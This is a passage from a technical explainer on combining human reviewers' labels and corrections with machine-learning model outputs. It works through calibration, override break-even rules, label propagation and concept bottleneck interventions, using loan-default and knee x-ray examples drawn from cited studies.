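Analysts first calibrate the model. Kerrigan and colleagues use temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which corrects an overconfident model. The analysts then estimate the person's confusion matrix from past cases with known outcomes. For each new case, they multiply the two and normalise:

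probability of class j = C(i, j) × m(j) / sum of C(i, k) × m(k) over all classes k

Here i is the label the person gave, m(j) is the model's calibrated probability for class j, and C(i, j) is how often the person gives label i when the true class is j.

Suppose a bank sorts borrowers into those who will pay on time, pay late or default. For one borrower, the model's raw probabilities are 78%, 20% and 2%. Past outcomes show that the model is overconfident, and applying a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to about 60%, 30% and 10%. The reviewer labels the borrower "default".

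| True outcome | Model, calibrated | How often the reviewer writes "default" | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 60% | 5% | 3.0% | 22% |
| Late | 30% | 15% | 4.5% | 33% |
| Default | 10% | 60% | 6.0% | 44% |

The products add up to 13.5%, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. "Default" is now the most probable outcome. The probability of late payment has also risen slightly, because this reviewer sometimes writes "default" for people who only pay late. Without calibration, the same label would have produced 48%, 37% and 15%, and the bank would have reported "on time".

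### How much accuracy improved

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs that people had labelled online. CIFAR-10H has ten classes of small images, and ImageNet-16H has sixteen classes of images with four levels of added noise. These are some of the error rates:

| Images | Model | Person | Model alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 3.8% |
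| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-164 | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet-16H, least noise | VGG-19 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet-16H, most noise | VGG-19 | 39.8% | 22.1% | 19.6% |

The gain was large when the person and the model were about equally accurate and small when one was much more accurate. It also depended on using the model's probabilities. When the researchers kept only the model's top label, combining the person's label with ResNet-164's gave an error rate of 4.7%, no better than the person alone. A lender that saves "approve" or "refer" but discards the score therefore loses most of the information this method could use.

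The combination beat both the person and the model with only ten labelled images. Ten images are too few to estimate the 100 cells of a confusion matrix. The method starts by assuming that the person is right about as often as the model was on its training images, and ten cases barely change that assumption. The labels also came from many people, with one chosen at random for each image. The result therefore shows that a reasonable guess about the average online worker works well on photographs. Even a bank with few defaults would need far more than ten cases to tell whether a particular loan reviewer deserves a ratio of 4 or 19.

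The combination's error rate depends on the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Kerrigan and colleagues combined one set of human labels with versions of a model that made identical predictions but differed in confidence. The combination's error rate approached the model's own as the model became more overconfident, and the person's as it became underconfident. An overconfident model can therefore leave a reviewer with almost no influence, even though the system counts every label.

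### A second person, a second model or one of each

An organisation that gets two opinions on each case can pair a person with a model, two people, or two models. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared all three kinds of pair on the noisy photographs, using 28,997 classifications by 145 people and five types of neural network. Its statistical model also estimates how strongly the two members' confidence is correlated.

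Pairs of one person and one network often did best because their errors overlapped less. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 for these pairs, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. Adding a network less accurate than the person could therefore help more than adding a second person.

A person paired with a network did better than two people or two networks only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. Pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest network, was not always better than pairing two people. A large enough gap in accuracy would make two of the more accurate kind better than a mixed pair, even if the person's and the network's errors were unrelated. The study's networks date from 2012 to 2016, so the advantage of mixed pairs may not hold for tasks where models have since become much more accurate than people.

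People also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. On the noisiest images, using these ratings raised the mixed pairs' accuracy from 73.8% to 74.8%. Using the networks' probabilities instead of their labels alone raised it from 70.1% to 74.8%. A confidence box is easy to add to the reviewer's form, but these results suggest that saving the model's full output matters more.

### When the reviewer has already seen the prediction

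The formula relies on the independence assumption from the loan file, which is that the person's label is unrelated to the model's output among cases with the same true outcome. The people who labelled the photographs had never seen a model's prediction, but someone who overrides a model usually has, so their label may depend on it.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, measured how much seeing a model's prediction sways people. They asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The model was unsure about these photographs and wrong on half of them. Showing its prediction raised agreement with it by 8 percentage points. The increase was 11.6 points when people had little confidence in their answers and 4.5 points when they had more. On photographs that the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were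 right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models the decision of a person advised by an AI as a weighted sum of the person's own evidence and the AI's. The advice changes the decision whenever the sum and the person's own evidence favor different classes.

The loan file shows how much this double counting can distort the reported value. Suppose the weaker reviewer, who errs 20% of the time in each direction, now sees the model's label and copies it on half of all files, and that the model's labels are right for 90% of defaulters and 90% of non-defaulters. The reviewer's confusion matrix then improves to 85% correct and 15% wrong for each group, because half of the labels are the model's.

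Take 1,000 applicants whom the model puts at 10%, of whom 100 default:

| Reviewer's label | Files | Actual defaults | True default rate | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No default" | 870 | 60 | 6.9% | 1.9% |
| "Default" | 130 | 40 | 31% | 39% |

The formula's larger relative error is for the 870 borrowers whose predictions the reviewer did not override. It treats the reviewer's agreement as strong independent evidence and understates their risk by a factor of more than three. A bank that calculated its capital from the combined values would hold too little against these borrowers.

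People make a similar mistake when they combine the evidence in their heads. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses people who treat an AI's advice as separate from their own information when both draw on the same facts. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes these people less accurate, and only a stronger one helps. If the overlap is large, advice is never worth giving, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

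### Recording the label first, or counting overrides

The most direct remedy is to have the reviewer enter a label before seeing the model's output. The reviewer can change the label afterwards, but the formula should use the first one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that measuring the possible gain from combining people and models requires independent decisions by both on representative cases. A bank could therefore estimate reviewers' error rates by hiding the output on a random sample of files, but it would need a first label for every file on which it wanted to combine the label with the model's probabilities.

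Human and model errors remain partly dependent even when people don't see the model's output, because some cases are hard for both. In the wildlife experiment, people who had not seen the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of the images that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Kerrigan and colleagues found almost no dependence for the CIFAR-10H images but more for ImageNet-16H, especially at high noise. At the highest noise level, the combination was also less well calibrated than the model alone, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 8.5 percentage points instead of 7.3. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) presents a method that estimates the dependence instead of assuming there is none, but the calculation is more complicated.

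A bank that cannot change the order of work can estimate reliability from overrides alone. It collects past files on which the model gave about a 10% probability of default and the reviewer wrote "default", then counts how many of those borrowers defaulted. In the example, 40 of 130 did, so the bank assigns the next such file a 31% probability. This method needs no independence assumption, because the count already includes any influence the model had on the reviewer.

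Overrides are rare, so the estimate is imprecise. With 130 overrides, the 95% interval around 31% is about 8 percentage points either way, and with 20 it is about 20 points. The count also becomes outdated if the bank replaces the model or redesigns the screen, since reviewers may then respond differently. The bank would also have to lend to a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise decline in order to observe their outcomes.

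### The break-even rule

Counting overrides also answers a simpler question, which is whether to report them at all. With two classes, a model and a reviewer who disagree cannot both be wrong. Let q be the share of overrides that are right. On 100 overridden files, reporting the overrides produces 100 × (1 − q) errors, and reporting the model's labels produces 100 × q. If both kinds of error cost the same, reporting the override is therefore more accurate exactly when overrides are right more than half the time. Files without an override get the same label either way, so they do not affect the comparison:

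change in accuracy = share of files overridden × (2q − 1)

If reviewers override 5% of files and are right on 60% of those, accuracy rises by one percentage point.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this condition "human correction". They prove that if the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision never departs from a label on which both agree, the final decision beats both of them exactly when the condition holds. They also published counts from seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. The table counts every final decision that differed from the AI's answer as an override:

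| Task | Overrides | Overrides that were right | AI alone | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 452 | 45% | 80.2% | 77.3% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 174 | 41% | 70.0% | 66.4% |
| Spinal X-rays | 80 | 69% | 77.8% | 88.2% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 1,116 | 37% | 83.5% | 77.9% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 699 | 48% | 80.8% | 80.3% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 906 | 60% | 80.0% | 84.2% |
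| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 1,623 | 74% | 72.9% | 80.2% |

The final decision was more accurate than the AI only in the three rows where overrides were right more than half the time, as it must be. In four studies out of seven, all using a simulated AI, trained clinicians' overrides were right half the time or less. Their overrides were right more than half the time in both studies that used a real tool, perhaps because real tools make mistakes that an expert can recognise, but two studies are too few to establish that. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who rejected the AI's advice were right about 43% of the time, a figure inferred from the averages.

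With three or more classes, the model and the reviewer can both be wrong, so an override is worth reporting if it is more likely to be right than the label it replaces. In the three-class example, the reviewer's "default" had a probability of 44% and the model's "on time" had 22%, so reporting the override was the better choice even though it was more likely to be wrong than right.

Unequal costs move the threshold. Reporting an override pays if

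q > cost of a wrong override / (cost of a wrong override + cost of a wrong model label)

If a missed default costs four times as much as a wrongly declined applicant, an override from "no default" to "default" needs to be right more than 20% of the time, and the reverse override more than 80% of the time. European banks limit upgrades more tightly than downgrades, which fits this logic.

A bank needs a fair number of overrides to apply the rule with confidence. If 60 of 100 overrides were right, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, which barely excludes break-even.

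The rule also gives one answer for all overrides, whereas a soft input in effect applies the rule separately at each level of the model's output. The weaker reviewer's independent "default" label is right 31% of the time when the model gives a 10% probability of default, and 63% of the time when the model gives 30%. If both kinds of error cost the same, the bank should report the override only in the second case.

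### What a single label leaves out

Even among cases where the model gives the same probability, some overrides are much better founded than others. In the original loan file, the weaker reviewer wrote "default" for 260 of the 1,000 applicants at 10%, and 80 of them defaulted. Suppose 60 of these labels were based on a letter of dismissal from the applicant's employer, and 48 of those applicants defaulted. The other 200 were based on a general impression, and 32 of those applicants defaulted.

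| Basis for "default" | Files | Defaults | Actual rate | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of dismissal | 60 | 48 | 80% | 31% |
| General impression | 200 | 32 | 16% | 31% |
| Both | 260 | 80 | 31% | 31% |

The combined probability is right on average but badly wrong for each group. With a cut-off of 50%, the soft rule reports "no default" for all 1,000 applicants and makes 100 errors. If the bank reported only the overrides that were based on a letter, it would make 64 errors.

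*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is general. The proofs assume that the person and the model are each calibrated within the groups of cases they can tell apart. If the independence assumption also holds, the combined value stays calibrated within the model's groups but usually not within the person's, because the person supplies only one label and the confusion matrix averages over the different cases that can lead to it. In a simulation of a simpler combination method, the average calibration error was zero within the model's groups and between 0.09 and 0.14 within the person's.

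They also prove that the formula can make a perfect model's predictions worse. Suppose the model already uses every fact the reviewer knows, and its 10% probability of default is correct. The reviewer's "default" label then adds no information, but the formula still raises the probability to 31%.

Their tests on ImageNet-16H examined this double counting with real human labels. They varied the temperature of a VGG-19 network and combined each version with a person's label for the same image. The best-calibrated network never produced the best combined prediction. They also ran a test on skin lesions in which the model saw only the image and a simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. With the information separated this way, the best-calibrated model produced the best combination.

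This is consistent with Kerrigan and colleagues' finding that calibrating a network usually beat using its raw probabilities, because a temperature that suits the network alone can improve on the raw output without being the best one for the network and the human label combined. A bank should therefore choose the temperature by testing the combined value on past files. Kerrigan and colleagues also recalibrated the combined value itself, which cut the gap on the noisiest images from 8.5 to 4.5 percentage points without changing any label. Neither step would separate the letters from the impressions. That requires a separate reliability estimate for each reason.

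### Why no fixed formula is safe everywhere

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no label will sometimes be less accurate than the worse of the two predictors, unless it essentially always follows the same predictor. A bank therefore can't safely avoid all this estimation by asking reviewers for probabilities, checking that they are calibrated and applying a standard formula.

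A small example shows how this happens:

| Files | Model's probability of default | Reviewer's probability of default | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 80% | 200 |
| 100 | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| 100 | 40% | 80% | 40 |

The model and the reviewer are both calibrated. Of the 300 files that the model gives an 80% chance of default, 240 default, and of the 100 it gives a 40% chance, 40 default. The reviewer's numbers are the same. With a cut-off of 50%, each alone makes 100 errors. Averaging their probabilities gives 60% whenever they disagree, so the bank reports "default" on all 400 files and makes 120 errors. Following whichever is more confident has the same result.

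A bank that had recorded both numbers and the outcomes would see that only 40% of the disputed borrowers default. It would report "no default" for them and make 80 errors, fewer than the model or the reviewer would make alone. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around their theorem, this kind of joint record and independent predictions, but nobody can guarantee independence when a person and a model judge the same file.

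The theorem also allows for a predictor who is certain and, being calibrated, always right. One party can then make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious mistakes. The pathologist's power to reject an unusable liver slide resembles this arrangement. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a reviewer who is right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often on the files where the model disagrees.

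### What an auditor needs to reproduce a combined value

This invented record covers the combined value in the three-class example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | 4.2 |
| Raw output (on time, late, default) | 78%, 20%, 2% |
| Temperature | 2.0, fitted on 5 January 2026 |
| Reviewer's label | "Default", 12 March 2026, 10:05 |
| When the reviewer first saw the output | 10:06 |
| Reliability table | Reviewer 17, dated 5 January 2026 |
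| How often the reviewer wrote "default" | 20 of 400 on-time payers, 15 of 100 late payers, 12 of 20 defaulters |
| Combined value | 22%, 33%, 44% |
| Reported value | "Default", the most probable class |

The auditor can repeat the calculation from these entries without running the model. The version number still matters, because a temperature fitted to one version may not suit the next. If reviewers see the model's output before they write a label, their error rates also depend on the version.

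The result can depend on which version of the reliability table is used. Suppose the bank updates the table in July and finds that the reviewer now writes "default" for 12% of on-time payers instead of 5%. An auditor who applied the July table to the March file would get 41%, 25% and 34%, and would wrongly conclude that the bank should have reported "on time". *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) presents a method that continuously tracks such changes in each person's performance. A bank that used it would have to save the rates it applied to each file, because they could differ from one file to the next.

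The sample size shows how far the result can be trusted. The reviewer's 60% rate for defaulters comes from 12 of 20 cases, and a true rate of 40% could also produce that count. At 40%, the combined probabilities would be 26%, 39% and 35%, and the reported value would be "late". If the bank started from an assumed confusion matrix, as Kerrigan and colleagues did, the record should also include those starting values, because with only 20 defaulters they may affect the result as much as the data do.

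Saving the code that produced the table is a poor substitute for saving the table itself. Nalisnick and colleagues list software versions and data splits, but they drew the human labels and the splits at random and averaged over five runs. A bank that estimated its table from a random sample could rerun the same code two years later, draw a different sample and get different rates.

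## How one corrected value changes a model's other predictions

A reviewer who overrides the prediction for one loan file usually changes only that prediction. But some models link their predictions, so correcting one value also changes others that nobody has reviewed. These values may belong to other people, as when software gives similar borrowers similar labels, or to the same case, as when a diagnosis depends on several features of an x-ray.

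### Labels that spread between similar cases

Label propagation uses the few cases that people have labelled to label many others. It treats the cases as a graph and spreads labels along the links between them. The more alike two cases are, the higher the weight of their link.

In 2002, Xiaojin Zhu and Zoubin Ghahramani published a version that holds people's labels fixed. Each round replaces every case's score with the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, then resets the labelled cases to their original labels (Zhu, 2005, *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*). The rounds continue until the scores stop changing. The reset keeps the original labels from fading, so it works as a hard constraint.

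Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, let the labels drift instead:

new score = α × weighted average of neighbours' scores + (1 − α) × original label

The original label is 0 for an unlabelled case, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbours count. The full formula also adjusts for the number and strength of each case's links, but this makes no difference in the example below, where every case's link strengths add up to 1.

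This example uses four loan applicants' files, where +1 means "default" and −1 means "no default". Reviewers have correctly labelled files 1 and 2 "no default" and wrongly labelled file 3 "default". Nobody has reviewed file 4. Files 1 and 2 are very similar, as are files 3 and 4, so the link within each pair has a weight of 0.6. All other links between files have a weight of 0.2.

With fixed labels, file 4 scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2. The score is positive, so file 4 becomes "default". If nobody had labelled file 3, files 3 and 4 would both have scored −1. The reviewer's mistake on file 3 also made the label for file 4 wrong, even though the reviewer never considered that applicant.

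| Treatment of people's labels | File 3 (wrongly labelled) | File 4 (never reviewed) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | +1.00, "default" | +0.20, "default" |
| Drifting, α = 0.2 | +0.73, "default" | +0.02, "default" |
| Drifting, α = 0.5 | +0.36, "default" | −0.03, "no default" |
| Drifting, α = 0.99 | −0.24, "no default" | −0.24, "no default" |

In the widely used programming library scikit-learn, the default setting for *LabelSpreading* is 0.2, whereas Zhou and colleagues used 0.99 in all their tests. A bank would keep both errors with the library's default and remove both with the paper's value.

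The result at 0.99 is better only because the reviewer was wrong. If the third applicant had been about to default, the same calculation would have erased a correct override. The formula applies one α to every label, whoever gave it, so it lacks the adjustment for reliability that defines a soft input. The tests by Zhou and colleagues do not show how often drift corrects people's mistakes, because they counted errors only on unlabelled cases.

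Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2006) point out in *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion* that relabelling can help when some labels are wrong, and perhaps even when they are all correct. One genuine defaulter among many sound borrowers can mislead predictions about the others. That is a reason to let the calculation adjust the defaulter's label, but not to change the bank's record of the defaulter. The bank can use file 3's adjusted score to predict file 4 and still report the reviewer's label for file 3.

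Two reviewers may also disagree about the same file. Most older graph methods cannot accept conflicting labels, according to *Probabilistic Label Spreading* (2026), which presents a method that spreads probabilities from a few unreliable labels.

### Correcting a feature instead of the outcome

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named features, such as "bone spur present", and then calculates the outcome from those features alone. An expert can replace a feature value and have the model recalculate the outcome.

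Suppose a simple model estimates the chance of severe arthritis from a knee x-ray:

chance of severe arthritis = 5% + 35% × chance of a bone spur + 50% × chance of a narrowed joint space

For one patient, the model puts the chance of a spur at 80% and of narrowing at 60%, so its prediction is 5% + 28% + 30% = 63%. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its chance to 0%. The model's prediction then falls to 5% + 0% + 30% = 35%.

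This is an input override, like the corrected salary in the loan file. Unlike the salary, which came from the applicant, the 80% was a model output, so an auditor needs the model's original values for both the spur and the arthritis.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested such corrections on knee x-rays, using ten features that radiologists also use to grade arthritis. They simulated the expert by replacing predicted features with the values on record. Correcting two features cut the typical error (root mean square error) from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Because the recorded values came mostly from a single radiologist, the researchers suggested that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said that showing this would take studies with real users.

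They also trained a version that put much more weight on predicting the grade than the features. Replacing its predicted features with the recorded values slightly increased its error. A bank or hospital therefore cannot assume that a model with an accurate final output will improve when its features are corrected.

### Experts who are unsure

A radiologist may be unsure whether a spur is present, for example because part of the joint is hard to see. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied corrections that express such doubt. In simulations, models trained only on firm labels improved far less with uncertain corrections than with certain ones. Training on somewhat uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

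They also used a set of bird photographs whose annotators had marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The researchers had to choose a probability for "probably", and the choice sometimes changed accuracy greatly. In the knee example, if the radiologist writes "probably no spur" and the software treats this as a 10% chance of a spur, the chance of severe arthritis is about 39%. If the software treats it as a 30% chance of a spur, the chance of severe arthritis is about 46%. The log should therefore include both the radiologist's word and the number the software used.

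Asking people for numbers avoids this guesswork, but their numbers can be inaccurate. Collins and colleagues had 89 online participants give probabilities for the features of birds. On average, they overstated high probabilities and understated low ones. Some of their entries corrected the model's species prediction, while others turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

### Corrections that update related features

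In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, marking the spur as absent leaves the chance of narrowing at 60%, even if the two usually occur together. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that learns which features occur together and updates them all after one correction. For example, if a user says that a bird is mainly yellow, the model also raises the chance that its crown is yellow.

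The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

change for the related feature = (covariance ÷ variance of the corrected feature) × change for the corrected feature

Covariance measures how strongly the two features vary together. Suppose the ratio is one half, so the log-odds of narrowing change by half as much as the log-odds of a spur. If the correction moves the odds of a spur from 4:1 to 1:4, it divides them by 16. The odds of narrowing are then divided by the square root of 16, which is 4. They fall from 6:4 to 3:8, or from 60% to about 27%, and the chance of severe arthritis is then about 19% instead of 35%.

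The method treats the radiologist's correction in two ways. In the formula for arthritis, the correction is a hard constraint that sets the spur's value to 0. For narrowing, the correction is only evidence, and the method stops the odds of a spur at 1 to 4 so that one correction does not outweigh everything else the model found in the image.

Suppose the clinic refers patients above 25% to a surgeon. It would refer this patient at 35% but not at 19%, so the decision depends on a change to the joint-space estimate, which the radiologist never checked.

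In tests on bird photographs and other data, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that their model improved more than ordinary ones after corrections, especially when users corrected only a few features. All the corrections matched the labels in the data. The researchers acknowledge that human corrections can be wrong and leave the user's uncertainty to later research. A wrong correction would also shift the related features in the wrong direction.

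### What happens when corrections are wrong

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, measured the cost of wrong corrections by generating pictures of fictional robots, for which they knew every true feature. The model had to sort the robots into two types. The researchers compared perfect corrections with those of a simulated expert who was right about each feature 80% of the time. These are the results for a standard model that used the correct set of features:

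| Corrections per robot | Accuracy with perfect corrections | Accuracy with the 80% expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% |
| All uncertain features | 92.0% | 86.0% |

Accuracy was highest after a single correction by the expert, because the system started with the feature most likely to change the result. Further corrections lowered accuracy, presumably because the expert began replacing values that the model already had right. An organisation with fallible reviewers should therefore direct them to the one or two features that matter most, instead of asking them to check everything.

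A language model and the simulated expert were each right about 80% of the time when correcting features, but the language model achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the expert. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the feature that most often needed correcting. A soft input would therefore need a separate reliability estimate for each feature rather than one average.

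Even perfect corrections can lower a model's accuracy. When Skirzyński and colleagues trained a standard model on features that another AI system had labelled, its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% when they corrected every uncertain feature with labels from the same data. The model had learned to rely on information in the exact probabilities, such as the difference between 70% and 80%, which a "yes" or "no" removes. Rounding the model's own answers to yes or no lowered accuracy by a similar amount. An auditor who saw only that accuracy fell after human corrections might blame the reviewers for a fault in the model.

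*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models that gained more from correct feature values also lost more from incorrect ones, so making a model respond more strongly to corrections also makes wrong corrections more harmful.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested a total of 705 people with models that were right on 80% of the items shown. In one study, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw the model's label, and 83% when they also saw its features. Letting them edit the features did not improve their accuracy further. The features were partly subjective, such as whether an email creates time pressure.

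In the other study, participants told two sparrow species apart by their markings. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that these models help only when the task seems difficult, the features are easy to identify and people actively use the editing tool. This suggests letting staff override features they can check against an image, such as a bone spur, rather than vague ones such as "quality of management".

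### When overrides become training labels

If an organisation both trains and tests a model on overrides, the reviewers' mistakes count as correct answers. Take the 1,000 applicants to whom the loan model gave a 10% chance of default. The weaker reviewer wrote "default" for 260 of them, and only 80 of those defaulted. Suppose the bank trains a new model that reproduces the reviewer's labels perfectly:

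| Model | Matches the reviewer's labels | Matches what borrowers did |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, "no default" for everyone | 74% | 90% |
| New model, copies the reviewer | 100% | 80% |

A bank that scored both models against its own records would replace the better model with the worse one.

The opposite problem arises when reviewers accept the model's output without checking it. The "human" labels are then the model's own predictions, and retraining on them resembles self-training, in which a model learns from its most confident predictions. Zhu notes that a mistake can reinforce itself in self-training. If the bank treats a low override rate as a sign of accuracy, the model will seem to improve as reviewers stop checking it.

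*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports an experiment with concept bottleneck models in which higher agreement with the model did not always come with higher accuracy. Experts who could not edit features agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. Experts who could edit features were more accurate. Among non-experts, editing increased agreement with the model in every group but improved accuracy only in the group using an inaccurate model.

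Wrong labels for features can do wider damage than wrong labels for outcomes, because the model calculates every outcome from its features. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes this point about annotation errors and proposes a training method that reduces models' sensitivity to them. Keeping such errors out is still better, so each training label should be stored with its source: an observed outcome, a reviewer who had not seen the model's output, a reviewer who had, or the model itself.

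### Questioning a label before accepting it

"Skeptical learning" lets a system question a person's label before training on it. *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2024) describes the steps. The person and the model label the case independently. If the labels differ and there is enough reason to doubt the person's, the system asks whether they accept the model's label. If they refuse, the system keeps their label.

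The method is therefore a hard constraint preceded by a question. Unlike a soft input, it lets the reviewer reverse the output in every file, which matters under the EU's AI Act.

Versions differ in how they decide that a label is suspicious. *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (2020) describes the original method, which weighs the system's confidence in its prediction against its confidence in the user, based on the user's past mistakes. *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs* (2022) uses a simpler margin:

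suspicion = probability of the model's preferred label − probability of the person's label

In the loan file, the model assigns 90% to "no default" and 10% to the reviewer's label, "default", so the suspicion is 80 percentage points. If the model assigned 45% to "default", the suspicion would be 10 points, and the bank might accept the label without questioning it.

Early on, the model has learned little and accepts most labels. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) explains that accepting one wrong label at this stage can lead the model to accept later wrong labels on similar cases. The 2020 paper describes the opposite fault, in which an overconfident model keeps challenging users no matter how accurate their past labels were, which overloads and alienates them. *Help the machine to help you* (2025) evaluates the method in everyday life, using software that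 predicts people's locations from sensor readings and asks them only when a prediction is uncertain.

Fewer errors after a challenge do not prove that the reviewer thought again. Suppose the bank questions all 260 of the weaker reviewer's "default" labels:

| Reviewer's response | Correct "default" labels kept | Wrong "default" labels kept | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every label | 80 | 180 | 200 |
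| Withdraws half at random | 40 | 90 | 150 |
| Withdraws mostly wrong ones | 60 | 45 | 85 |

Total errors include defaulters whom the reviewer no longer flags. Withdrawing overrides at random removes 50 errors because most of these overrides were wrong. Only the last response results in fewer errors than the 100 that the model's label would produce alone. To find out which response it is getting, the bank has to keep each withdrawn label and compare it with whether the borrower defaulted. It should also record when it asked the question, so that it knows which label was independent of the model.

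### Values that nobody reviewed

When a correction changes a linked field, the model produced the new value, so the record should not present it as the reviewer's finding. In the knee example, the radiologist ruled out a spur but said nothing about the joint space.

A sensible rule is to apply linked changes automatically, marked as unreviewed, if they leave every reported label and decision the same. If a linked change would reverse a decision, a person should check the field first. The clinic should therefore report 35% for now, which includes the radiologist's correction but not the linked change, and show the 19% beside it as a reason to look at the joint space. The chance of severe arthritis becomes 55% if the radiologist finds narrowing and 5% if there is none.

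This rule gives up some accuracy where corrections are nearly always right, because tests by Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that linked updates help in those settings. But those tests cannot show what happens when a tired radiologist corrects the wrong feature, and checking one more feature takes little effort.

A stricter rule should apply when a correction changes the prediction for another person. File 4 became "default" because of a reviewer's opinion about a different applicant. An American lender that declined file 4 would have to give the applicant the principal reasons, and it would struggle to find them in the application. The bank should keep the earlier "no default" until someone has reviewed file 4 itself.

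An auditor also needs to see which correction caused each change. For the knee x-ray, the entries might look like this:

| Field | Before | After | Cause | Reviewed by a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spur | 80% | Absent | Correction 1, by the radiologist | Yes |
| Joint space narrowing | 60% | 27%, held for review | Linked to correction 1 | No |
| Severe arthritis, reported | 63% | 35% | Correction 1 only | Calculated |
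| Severe arthritis, not reported | 63% | 19% | Correction 1 and linked change | Calculated |

If the radiologist later withdraws correction 1, the clinic can find and reverse everything that followed from it. The log also needs the model version and the ratio that linked the two features. For label propagation, it needs α and the graph's links as they were that day, because each new case can change them.

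A log of what people typed would contain only the first row. Such a log might satisfy the American rule on electronic records, but the international standard for clinical trials also covers automated actions. When the clinic retrains its model, the "No" in the last column also keeps the 27% from entering the training data as a radiologist's reading.
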